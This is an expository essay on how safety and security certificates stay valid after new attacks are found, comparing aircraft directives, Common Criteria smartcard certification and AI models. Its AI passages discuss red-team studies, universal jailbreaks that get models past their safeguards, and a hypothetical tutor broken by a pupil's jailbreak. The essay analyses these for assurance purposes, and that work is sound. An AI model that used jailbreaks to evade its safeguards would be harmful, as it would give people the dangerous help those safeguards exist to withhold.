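# Keeping a safety certificate valid after new attacks are discovered: aircraft, security products, medical devices and AI

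## What a certificate says, and what a new attack does to it

A safety or security certificate is an independent body's statement that a specific version of a product met stated requirements when testers examined it. Aviation authorities issue certificates for aircraft designs, and national security agencies issue them for products such as smartcards. Regulators approve medical devices in much the same way. Airlines, hospitals, governments and insurers rely on these decisions without repeating the tests, which most of them could not do.

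People continue to find ways to defeat a product after it passes its tests, but its certificate does not change automatically when they do. Aviation, IT security and medical-device regulation each have procedures for flaws discovered after approval. The problem is more acute for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because users and researchers keep finding new ways around the safeguards against harmful help.

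### Who issues a certificate, and who relies on it

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) defines a European cybersecurity certificate as a document in which a relevant body attests that a product, service or process has been evaluated against the specific security requirements of a European scheme. The definition covers a completed evaluation and does not address how the product will fare later. Under the Act, the "assurance level", which indicates how demanding the evaluation was, is a basis for confidence but "does not measure the security" of the product. According to the preamble, even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security.

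A 2025 smartcard certificate shows how the developer, the laboratory and the certification body divide the work. Infineon Technologies developed a family of smartcard controllers, the chips that run smartcards, and applied for the certificate. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory recognised by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), evaluated the chips and finished on 1 July. BSI checked the laboratory's conclusions against its evidence and issued the certificate on 10 July (BSI, 2025). BSI is the certification body here, the organisation that issues, confirms, suspends or withdraws a certificate.

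The certificate covers only the fourteen hardware identifiers, three firmware versions and numbered releases of several software libraries that BSI lists. It holds only if the customer follows the official guidance on configuration and operation and uses the product in the environment described in its Security Target. That document sets out what the product protects, which threats it must withstand and what its surroundings must provide. BSI does not rate the encryption and decryption algorithms, and it neither endorses the product nor offers a warranty.

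A certificate has to name a version because resistance to attack can change between releases, as it has with AI models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched attacks against three releases of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, with testers playing the part of attackers. Resistance improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in Fable 5.1, which looked like a minor update. The type of request each model resisted least also changed, from operational and technical requests for Opus 4.8 to requests for information for Fable 5. This is only one study, and its verdicts required agreement from at least four in five judges on a panel. Still, a buyer who assumed that Fable 5's good result also applied to Fable 5.1 would have been wrong.

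A relying party is anyone who acts on a certificate, such as a buyer, user, insurer or regulator. Some relying parties need the certificate for much longer than the certification body is willing to vouch for the product. According to Eurosmart (2022), an industry association, identity documents with a chip usually stay in use for ten years, and laws and supply contracts require the chip's security certificate to remain valid all that time. Eurosmart accepted that the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, works well for chip software that is about to go on the market, but found it less than satisfactory for software in documents that citizens already carry. The association represents an industry with an obvious interest in the outcome, but the mismatch is real, since BSI's smartcard certificate of July 2025 runs for only five years.

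It is less settled who could issue a comparable statement about an AI system. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Their purpose, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is to stop AI companies from being the only ones to evaluate their own technology. That title overstates the laws, since developers need no audit to do business in the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The laws require auditors to register from 2029 (a later executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year), bar them from assessing their own earlier work, and create a voluntary tier of state-credentialed "Independent Verification Organizations". The audits cover the internal controls,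 processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A clean audit report would therefore be some evidence of how well a company runs its safety work, but arguably rather little evidence that its model can withstand a determined attacker.

### Three things that can change after approval

After a certification body has issued a certificate, the product can change, its surroundings can change, and attackers can learn something new.

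A product changes when its maker ships a patch or a new release. Its surroundings change when somebody runs the same version on different hardware or opens it to a different group of users. In both cases the certificate no longer matches what is in use, and the remedy is to work out whether the difference matters. Attackers' knowledge can also grow, and this is the only change that can make a certificate false while the product and its use stay exactly as they were when tested.

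The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, make this distinction in their procedures. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a set of requirements from the standard's development board, treats a product as "changed" if it has a patch, a new release or a new operating environment, and requires the developer to analyse how the change affects the original result. The board deals separately with unaltered products that face new threats or attack techniques. It also warns that extending a certificate to a patched version gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate, so a product whose updates have all been approved can still be open to a widely known attack.

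The changes also differ in who knows about them. The maker knows when it has shipped a patch, and the customer knows when it has moved the product to a new setting, but a new attack may be known only to the person who found it. BSI requires certificate holders to report vulnerabilities immediately, whether the developer or a third party identified them, but holders can only report vulnerabilities they have been told about.

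One such discovery is EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon chips. The security researcher Thomas Roche found that some of these chips, and certain software libraries for them, leaked information through small differences in computing time. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, an attacker needs physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, which makes an attack less likely. Publishing the attack did not change the chips. A BSI spokesperson told heise online that some of the end products could receive updates, while others might need risk management, meaning their owners would have to decide whether to keep using them unchanged.

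### Technical and administrative validity

If a laboratory evaluated a product in July 2025 and the product passed, that remains true whatever is discovered later. A new attack disproves the conclusion people draw from the certificate, that the product resists attack today. The Common Criteria therefore distinguish two kinds of validity. Technical validity is whether the product still resists attack as certified. Administrative validity is whether the certificate is still listed as in force, regardless of new attacks.

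The distinction comes from CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), a two-page procedure that the board wrote because certification bodies had been issuing certificates without an end date, and a buyer looking at an old one could not estimate whether the product was still fit for use. The board rejected the option of printing a date until which the product will resist attack. A certificate records the level of assurance at the time of issue, and nobody can predict how attack methods will develop afterwards. Certificates therefore cannot give a period of technical validity, and they "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance".

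Even that may overstate what a certificate shows, because laboratories test against the methods they know, and an attacker may already have a better one. In the smartcard case, the certificate was also dated nine days after the evaluation ended.

The end date that certificates now carry is administrative. It governs how long the product appears on the public list of certified products and relates to the archiving of the evaluation evidence. The CCDB chose a default of five years to balance the needs of certification bodies and businesses, so the term is not a forecast of how long the product will resist attack. A product can therefore remain listed for years after someone breaks it, or come off the list when its term ends even though nobody has broken it.

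The CCDB leaves this gap to users and "risk owners", who should have a process for deciding whether to go on using a certified product. That makes sense for a bank with a security department, but is much less convincing for a small firm or a passport holder, since people rely on certificates because they cannot judge the product themselves. BSI goes somewhat further in its smartcard certificate. It tells the sponsor that resistance to new attack methods needs re-assessment, and recommends doing this regularly (e.g. once a year) where a user's risk management depends on fresh results. It also reserves the right to revoke the certificate, especially if an exploitable vulnerability becomes known. However, nobody has to follow the recommendation, and BSI is not obliged to revoke the certificate by a set date.

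### Random failure and deliberate attack

Certifiers cannot get round the problem by measuring how quickly products of a given kind become insecure, because that process is not comparable to the wear that engineers measure.

Suppose that a mechanical part fails on average once in 100,000 hours of flight. A fleet that flies a million hours a year will then see about ten failures a year. Engineers can set an inspection interval to match, and next year's service records will show whether the estimate was right. The method works because wear has no purpose behind it: a worn bearing in one aircraft does not teach the bearings in other aircraft how to fail. (Design errors, which sit in every copy of an aircraft from the first day, fit this picture less well, and aviation has separate rules for them.)

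Suppose that a security product withstands 999 of every 1,000 attempts to defeat it. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. The formula underestimates the risk because real attackers learn from their failures. After the first success, the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applies, because the attacker can repeat the input that worked and share it with others, whose success rate may be close to 100% from the first try.

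Service data are a poor guide to security for the same reason. Ten years without a reported problem are good evidence that a bearing is reliable, but for a security product they could mean that it is well protected, that attackers had little interest in it, or that an attacker succeeded and kept quiet about it.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and a claim that stops being true

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Under those rules, for instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but refuse to help synthesise certain controlled chemicals. Anthropic later reported that the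 first generation of these filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks may work for one request and fail for the next, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests of a given kind. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind Anthropic's filters of the same name, explains that universal jailbreaks matter more because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a technique that keeps working.

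The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the tested areas of misuse. By that measure, the testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the *Red-Team Study* obtained 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. The two results are compatible, since a technique can succeed occasionally without coming near 75%, but a certificate that reported only one of them would give a rather different impression depending on which it was. The leaderboard's cost figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower bounds on what an attacker using the same method would have to spend, and do not apply to an attacker with a better method.

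An average rate also describes only the attacks that were tested. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% under ordinary conditions to 18.65% under jailbreak attempts, averaged over all systems, types of hazard and attacks in the test. According to the benchmark's report, developers may increasingly set up their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks. A system could then score better without being any harder to defeat with a new attack.

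In an invented example, a school buys an AI homework tutor that explains mathematics exercises but withholds the finished solutions. In January a certification body examines version 2.0 as pupils use it on the school's website, and certifies that it does not reveal the solutions in the teacher's answer book. In March a pupil finds a way to word requests that makes the tutor reveal the solution to nearly every exercise in the book. This is a universal jailbreak, and by the evening the whole class has it. The tutor is still version 2.0, and the website, pupils and exercises are the same as in January. As far as anyone could tell, the claim was true when the certification body made it. It is now false, but the public list still shows the certificate with almost five years left.

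The certification body could have protected itself by claiming only that its testers had tried for forty hours and obtained no solutions. That claim would still be true after the pupil's discovery, but it would not help the school. In March, the school needs to know who must act on the tutor (its maker, the certification body, a regulator or the school itself), how soon they must act, and what the certificate states until they do.

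## Aviation: ordering a correction across every affected aircraft

When somebody finds a flaw in an aircraft design already in service, aviation law determines who must act and by when. The manufacturer must report the flaw and design a correction, the regulator decides whether to make the correction compulsory, and the owner of each affected aircraft must carry out any compulsory correction. The design usually stays approved, but it becomes illegal to fly an aircraft that does not meet the new conditions.

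In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, not an individual machine. An airworthiness directive is a legally binding FAA order to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance it names. This system works best for parts that fail by chance at a rate engineers can estimate. It is harder to apply when the danger depends on what pilots or attackers do.

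### Who has to report a defect, and how fast

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a guide to responsibilities, lists three duties for the holder of the type certificate. The holder must notify the FAA when it learns of a failure, malfunction or defect in something it made. It must also develop design changes to correct an unsafe condition and build the correction into future production.

The reporting duty comes from section 21.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. ARSA (2023), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces the text in its training material. The manufacturer must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable defect has occurred, with some leeway for weekends. It does not have to report a defect that it attributes to improper maintenance or use, or one that someone else has already reported.

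The 24-hour deadline runs from when the manufacturer concludes that there is a defect, not from when the defect first appears. A company that investigates slowly, or decides that an oddity is not a defect, can arguably wait much longer without missing it.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much the regulator depends on what a manufacturer chooses to tell it. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, several Boeing employees knew that a cockpit alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault and did not tell the FAA, the airlines or the pilots. The committee, though very critical of Boeing throughout, accepts that neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. Still, the approved design included a working alert, and the FAA did not know that new aircraft lacked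 one.

### How the FAA calculates the risk

FAA engineers first make a quick judgement, without a full calculation, about whether a reported problem is urgent. If it is, the agency acts and completes the analysis later. If it is not, but the problem needs further investigation, the engineers work out the risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the FAA set out in a 2011 handbook. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an expert review, gives the general formula:

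fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome × severity

An occurrence is the problem under study, such as a stuck valve, and an unsafe outcome is what it may cause, such as a crash. For a part that fails at a constant rate, engineers multiply the failure rate per flight hour by the hours the whole fleet will fly to get the number of occurrences. For a part that wears out, they use a statistical model in which failures become more frequent with age.

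When the FAA decides whether a condition needs correcting, it measures severity as the share of exposed people who would die. When it decides how long the correction may take, it instead uses the number of people who would die. The engineers also calculate the risk of death per flight hour for one person on board, which does not depend on fleet size.

They then compare the results with the guidelines in the handbook:

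| What the engineers calculate | Guideline (2011) | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life, with no correction | Above 0.02 for mainly commercial passenger fleets, 0.04 for others | Whether the condition needs correcting |
| Risk to one person, with no correction | Above 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same, where a small fleet keeps the fleet figure low |
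| Deaths expected across the fleet during the correction period | Above 3 | How long the correction may take |
| Risk to one person during the correction period | Above 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Whether urgent action may be necessary |
| Risk to one person during the correction period | Above 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Whether the aircraft is fit to carry passengers at all |

Suppose an airliner has a valve that sticks once in 10 million flight hours. There are 1,000 of these aircraft, and each will fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years, or 60 million hours in total. The engineers therefore expect six stuck valves. If one stuck valve in 100 causes an accident, and an accident kills half the people on board, the fleet risk is 6 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.03. This is above 0.02, so the valve needs correcting.

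The risk to any one passenger is one in two billion per flight hour, far below the guideline for individual risk. With 150 people on board each aircraft, the fleet can expect 0.225 deaths a year from stuck valves, and would take about 13 years to reach the fleet guideline of three. The airlines can therefore keep flying while the manufacturer designs a better valve. The correction should not take 13 years, because the fleet guideline is a maximum and the handbook calls for one as soon as reasonably practical.

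Under this method, a regulator can find a design unsafe and still leave it in service, because the finding is based on decades of flying by the whole fleet and the decision to let the aircraft fly is based on the months or years before the fix arrives.

The engineers take their figures to a Corrective Action Review Board, which decides whether there is an unsafe condition and whether the FAA should order a correction. Under the legal test in section 39.5 of the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an unsafe condition must exist in the product and be likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. If only one aircraft has the problem, the FAA deals with it by other means.

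The board may consider more than the numbers. An FAA office in Seattle, for instance, lets its staff argue that a condition is unsafe based on engineering judgement alone, as long as they document why. Only the FAA's Administrator can ground an aircraft type, and the guidance gives engineers no specific threshold for recommending it. The National Academies agreed with this, but asked the FAA to make sure the Administrator sees and understands the results when the consequences could be serious.

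### What a directive orders, and what happens to the certificate

The FAA normally proposes a directive, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that answers them. According to its *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the FAA can skip the proposal if owners must finish the work in less than 60 days, which is too soon for a round of comments. It then adopts the rule immediately and considers comments afterwards. The FAA issues an emergency directive, the most urgent kind, when a danger requires immediate action by owners or operators.

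The FAA sends an emergency directive directly to registered owners and operators. According to a draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, the directive binds only the people who receive it, so an owner who has only heard about it doesn't have to comply. The FAA therefore has to publish the same text in the Federal Register, the government's official daily publication, within 30 days so that it applies to everyone.

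A directive describes the unsafe condition, identifies the affected products and sets a compliance time, the period within which owners must act. It may require a repair, repeated inspections or a limit on how crews operate the aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)*, a guide to the contents of these orders, notes that some directives contain only limitations. When no permanent fix exists yet, the FAA can order an interim action and require the permanent fix later, usually in a new directive that replaces the old one.

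The FAA cannot always order an interim inspection and a permanent fix at the same time. Under the draft manual, it must justify skipping public comment separately for each action. It cannot skip consulting the industry about a redesigned part that will take two years to install just because the existing part urgently needs weekly inspections. This protects owners from expensive orders they had no chance to question, but it also means that an unsafe design may depend on a stopgap for longer.

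Anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, or a different compliance time, if it provides an acceptable level of safety, but the responsible FAA manager must approve it before it is used. For example, an airline with a modified aircraft may be unable to follow the instructions exactly, but may have a repair that works just as well.

Section 39.7 makes it a violation to operate a product that does not meet an applicable directive, and each flight counts as a separate violation. The main exception lets an owner fly the aircraft to a place that can do the required work, but the FAA may refuse this if the aircraft cannot make the trip safely.

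A directive normally leaves the type certificate in force and unchanged. In the draft manual, the FAA tells its staff not to drop a directive merely because the manufacturer assures them that every aircraft already has the fix. In the manual's words, "The unsafe design remains approved," and nothing guarantees that a modification will stay on the aircraft. A mechanic could later reinstall the original part, which would still match the approved design. The directive makes it illegal to fly the aircraft in that condition.

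For the same reason, a directive applies to an aircraft even if its owner has altered the area the directive addresses, and the FAA does not remove a directive just because all owners have complied. Anyone buying a used aircraft therefore has to check its directives as well as its type certificate. The smartcard regime described earlier has no equivalent binding condition.

### The 737 MAX: counting on pilots until the fix arrived

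A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent wrong data to MCAS, flight-control software that was new to the MAX. The data showed the nose as too high, so MCAS pushed it down.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It warned that a faulty sensor could pitch the nose down, and required airlines to inform pilots of the procedures for regaining control, but it did not mention the MCAS software. The House Transportation Committee found that the FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. The vast majority of crews had not heard of it before then.

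On 3 December the FAA completed a TARAM analysis of the risk of leaving the software unfixed. It projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, which the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). That article gives the life of the fleet as about 45 years, while the House committee gives 30 years and a toll of more than 2,900 deaths. Either lifespan implies a fatal crash every two or three years. The projection was more than 750 times the guideline of 0.02, so the software clearly needed correcting.

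The FAA did not dispute this. Its Administrator, Steve Dickson, later told the committee that by the time of the November directive, the agency had already determined that the permanent solution was a design change. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that he also told CNBC the December analysis was meant to help determine how quickly the FAA should require Boeing to make the change. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019.

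A rough calculation shows why a few more months of flying could look acceptable. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, the fleet would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. Around 350 aircraft flying from December 2018 until July 2019 would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years, or 0.14% of that total. Multiplying 15 crashes by 0.14% gives 0.02, or about a 2% chance of another fatal crash before the fix. Multiplying 2,900 deaths by the same share gives about four. On these assumptions, expected deaths in the interim period were close to the guideline of three or slightly over it, though the FAA would have used more exact figures for the fleet's flying hours.

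Boeing told FlightGlobal that the FAA's review board considered the directive, together with the company's guidance to pilots, sufficient until the new software was ready. The Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* reported a similar account from the FAA, which believed that instructions to crews would give Boeing time to install a fix. An FAA representative told the newspaper that such analyses often overstate the danger of a crash.

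In this case the calculation probably understated the risk. The analysis already took the directive into account, and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. The formula multiplies this failure rate by the other factors, so if one pilot in ten failed, every figure would be ten times as high, with a 20% chance of a crash before July and about 40 expected deaths.

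There were reasons to doubt the figure of one in 100. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to this kind of failure in four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. A single test does not establish a failure rate, but airline crews were expected to do better than a professional test pilot had done in a simulator, with a directive that did not name MCAS.

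The interim measure also depended on when the fix would be ready. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told representatives of American Airlines' pilots that it might take "six weeks-ish". A week later the FAA was working to a date of July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. Each additional month and aircraft increased passengers' exposure to the risk that the directive was meant to contain.

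An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. A crash in that period was roughly ten times as likely if one pilot in ten failed as if one in 100 did, so it was strong evidence against the lower figure, though not proof that it was wrong.

The FAA completed another analysis on 12 March, using the most likely scenario for the Ethiopian accident. Investigators worked overnight on satellite data that might support the suspected link, according to an FAA statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. The agency grounded the aircraft on 13 March. The FAA says the MAX's automated flight-control system went through a 20-month review and certification before the aircraft could return to service. By then Boeing had reversed its position on training and recommended that all MAX pilots train in a simulator.

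Later reviews found serious weaknesses in how the FAA calculated fleet risk, though they did not reject the idea of calculating it. The National Academies noted that the FAA's guidance called for comparing a single best estimate with a threshold, without considering the range of plausible values. The FAA had not updated its handbook in a decade, the accident rates behind the guidelines dated from 2002 to 2006, and the agency had only one expert in the method left. The panel made 13 recommendations, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with it (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The Department of Transportation's Inspector General made seven more (listed by HSToday), which the FAA accepted. One was to document how the agency reaches key safety decisions, such as whether to ground aircraft.

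In March 2025 the FAA published a new draft of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* for comment, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft recommends that engineers repeat the calculation with high and low values when they have had to rely on judgement. It lists human reliability, the input that mattered most for the MAX, as a typical one to vary.

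The draft also tells engineers not to use deliberately cautious estimates, because these could divert limited resources from other problems. That is reasonable when the FAA has to rank many faults, but less convincing when it has to decide whether to let a fleet with a known, potentially fatal fault keep flying, because underestimating the risk is then much worse than overestimating it. Testing a range of values would help in that situation only if the decision-makers were prepared to act on the pessimistic end of the range.

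### A deliberate attack: the TCAS II vulnerabilities

Pilots can be tested in simulators, but an attacker's behavior is much harder to quantify. In a 2025 case, regulators proceeded without quantifying it.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs them to climb or descend. On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published two vulnerabilities in TCAS II that researchers in Italy and Switzerland had reported. According to CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025), an attacker could make non-existent aircraft appear on the display and possibly trigger unnecessary instructions. On some aircraft, an attacker could also switch off the instructions.

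CISA consulted the FAA and the researchers about what to do. Airlines can upgrade to a newer collision-avoidance system, or to a newer transponder (the radio unit that TCAS II works with), to prevent an attacker from switching off the instructions. There was no remedy for the false aircraft. CISA considered an attack unlikely outside a laboratory because it would need very specific conditions, and the agency knew of no attacks that had used either flaw.

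The CISA advisory is not an airworthiness directive, so an airline that does nothing about it can keep flying without violating section 39.7. CISA "encourages" users to review its advisories, and this one sets no compliance time, even for the flaw that airlines can fix.

The flaws would easily meet the second half of the FAA's legal test because they are in the TCAS II standard and so affect equipment worldwide, not just one faulty unit. It is harder to decide whether they amount to an unsafe condition. The fleet-risk formula gives little help because its first factor is how often the problem occurs, and no attacks were known. Engineers could not simply enter zero, since the absence of known attacks is as poor a guide to risk here as it is for other security products.

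The probability that an occurrence leads to a crash is no easier to estimate. A valve sticks at random, usually when the crew can cope, whereas an attacker can wait for a busy airport, bad weather or two aircraft close together. Laboratory tests would show that the attack works, but not how often anyone would try it or how much damage they would choose to do.

CISA's judgement that an attack was unlikely may well have been right in January 2025, and ordering airlines worldwide to replace equipment would have been expensive. But the judgement depends on how difficult the attack is, which can change. It therefore needs a review date or a list of developments that would reopen it, such as cheaper equipment or a first attempt against a real flight. The advisory contains neither, though CISA does ask organisations to report suspected malicious activity so that it can compare incidents.

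If the FAA ordered a correction for a security flaw, the public might not see the order. The FAA's draft manual has a separate procedure for directives related to national transportation security, because disclosing the details could endanger flights. Ordinary directives must describe the unsafe condition so that owners understand what they are correcting, but describing a security flaw could help an attacker find the aircraft that still have it. Airlines can receive a restricted directive and act on it, but passengers and insurers cannot conclude from the public record alone that the FAA has ordered nothing.

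## Common Criteria: re-testing an unchanged product against new attacks

Certification bodies under the Common Criteria cannot order the owner of a smartcard or firewall to fix it, as the FAA can order the owner of an aircraft to repair it. They can have the product retested and revise its certificate, but the owner decides what to do next. The international rules provide for retesting an unchanged product only if the company that sponsored the certificate asks for it. The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, requires companies to report serious flaws and lets authorities order their own checks.

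### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

"Assurance continuity" is the Common Criteria's name for the three procedures that keep a certificate up to date. Which one applies depends on what has changed.

Maintenance is for a product whose changes do not weaken the assurance behind its certificate. The developer lists the changes, works out which original documents and test results each affects, and argues that the overall effect is minor. If the certification body agrees, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's public listing and publishes a shortened version of the analysis. A laboratory takes part only if the developer has changed how it develops or delivers the product. The procedure therefore depends on trust in the developer, which the CCDB lists among its assumptions.

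Re-evaluation applies to products whose changes may weaken assurance. A laboratory tests the new version, reusing earlier results where they still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate. A new product name is a typical minor change, while a new security function that the developer wants the certificate to cover is a major one. The amount of altered code is a poor guide, because changing a very small part can have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a widespread change can have none.

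Re-assessment is for a product that has not changed. A laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis, with new penetration tests where necessary, to see whether the product still resists attack at the certified level.

| | Maintenance | Re-evaluation | Re-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has changed | The product, in minor ways | The product, in ways that may weaken assurance | The attacks that people know about |
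| Who does most of the work | The developer | A laboratory | A laboratory |
| Does it cover new attacks? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual result | The old certificate also covers the new version | A new certificate | A decision on whether the old certificate stays valid |

Maintenance can easily mislead a buyer. Suppose somebody publishes an attack on a certified firewall in March. In May the manufacturer renames the firewall, and the certification body adds the renamed version to the certificate. This follows the rules and makes the listing look up to date, even though the attack works on both versions.

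This gap has grown. In version 2.2 of its requirements, from 2021, the CCDB generally allowed maintenance for up to two years after certification. Common Criteria's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese edition of version 3.1, repeats the warning that maintenance gives no assurance against new attacks. But according to its version history, developers can now apply for maintenance until the certificate expires, normally five years after certification. Version 3.1 also treats a series of minor changes as a major one when their effects on security add up, so a developer cannot avoid re-evaluation indefinitely by changing a product in small steps. That rule does not address an attack that works on every version of the product.

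Re-assessment is the newest of the three procedures. The Common Criteria's governing bodies published the first version of the requirements in February 2004, and it covered only maintenance and re-evaluation. Version 2.2 added re-assessment in 2021. For 17 years, the international requirements therefore had a procedure only for products that had changed, and not for unchanged products facing better attacks. Some countries have been slow to give re-assessment prominence. Sweden's certification body bases its procedures on version 3.1 of the CCDB requirements, but in March 2025 its overview of assurance continuity named only re-evaluation and maintenance.

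### What the laboratory does in a re-assessment

The laboratory that did the original evaluation also does the re-assessment. It starts with its old list of potential vulnerabilities, including any it set aside. Under the Common Criteria, a vulnerability is "residual" if exploiting it would take a stronger attacker than the certificate covers. Laboratories judge this by scoring the effort an attack needs, which is called its attack potential.

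An attack's score can fall over time, because an attack that once needed a specialist and a lot of equipment may later need only a published tool and a cheap instrument. A residual weakness can then become exploitable even though the product has not changed, so the laboratory rates the old attacks again and may test weaknesses it had set aside.

It also searches public sources for attack methods unknown at the time of the first evaluation. It judges the product against the level of resistance stated on the original certificate. The Common Criteria express this level on a scale called AVA_VAN, where level 5 is the highest and requires resistance to the most capable attackers.

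The laboratory cannot change the original Security Target. If that document includes the assumption that attackers will never get hold of the device, the laboratory does not test what happens when they do. A pass therefore means that the original claim still holds, but not that it still fits the way people use the product, which may have changed a great deal since the manufacturer wrote the claim.

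### The sponsor's choice

Under the international arrangement, re-assessment begins when the sponsor applies for it. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, also decides whether the certification body may publish the report. What happens to the certificate depends on both the result and that decision:

| Result of the re-assessment | The sponsor agrees to publish | The sponsor keeps the report private |
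|---|---|---|
| The product still reaches its certified level | The certification body extends the certificate | Nothing changes |
| The product no longer reaches that level | The certificate stays valid, but the level the product now reaches must be made public | The certificate is no longer valid and moves to the archive |

Common Criteria version 3.1 contains the same table. The rule for failed products makes some sense, because a sponsor who wants to keep the failure secret must give up the certificate. But if the failure is published, the certificate remains in force even though the product has fallen below its certified level, so buyers who check only whether the certificate is valid will still be misled.

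If a product fails re-testing and the result stays private, customers may not learn that a laboratory has broken it, because its certificate goes to the same archive as those that have reached their end date. A customer could notice that the certificate was archived before its printed end date, but would have to guess why.

The larger weakness is that the sponsor does not have to request a re-assessment. A manufacturer has reason to request one if it expects to pass, since it can gain several more years of validity, but not if it expects to commission evidence against its own product. Published results are therefore likely to be better than they would be if every certified product were re-assessed. Certification bodies may add stricter national rules, but the CCDB does not require them to.

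### Why certificates now expire

Expiry dates give sponsors a reason to have their products re-tested. The default validity period of five years comes from a CCDB resolution that took effect on 1 June 2019. Before then, a certificate with no end date stayed valid unless somebody withdrew it.

When its term ends, a certificate moves from the list of certified products to the archive, and the CCDB states that "Archived certificates can no more be considered valid." A successful re-assessment normally adds five years, but the board can set a different period for particular kinds of product.

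The five-year limit works reasonably well for a product that the manufacturer still wants to sell, because customers may insist on a current certificate. It works less well for the identity documents that Eurosmart complained about, because the manufacturer may have switched to a newer model long before the documents go out of use. If someone breaks a product soon after certification, the expiry date gives the sponsor no reason to re-test it for years.

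### What the EUCC requires after a discovery

The EUCC has applied since 27 February 2025. BSI (2026) has used it to certify another Infineon security chip, at AVA_VAN level 5. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the scheme's rules and places the first duties on the certificate's holder.

The certificate holder must watch for vulnerabilities in its product and publish a way for researchers and users to report them. Under Article 33, it must record each potential vulnerability and analyse its impact. If other certified products depend on the affected one, as a bank card depends on its chip, the holder must also inform the companies that hold certificates for those products.

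Article 34 requires the holder to judge the vulnerability against the claims in the certificate. Where applicable, this includes calculating how much effort an attack needs and comparing that with the certified AVA_VAN level. An attack that needs a well-equipped laboratory might not matter for a product certified at level 2, but it could mean that a product certified at level 5 doesn't meet its certified level.

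If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, Article 35 requires the holder to send a written report to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay. The report must describe the impact, the risk that an attack is close or already available, and any possible fixes. Details of how to exploit the flaw need protection, and the certification body leaves them out of the information it passes to the national authority.

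What happens next depends on the holder's findings:

- If the vulnerability is residual, the certificate can stay in force. The holder must keep watching it, in case a change in the product's surroundings makes it exploitable.
- If the vulnerability is not residual but the holder can fix it, the holder proposes a remedy under Article 36, and the certification body reviews the certificate.
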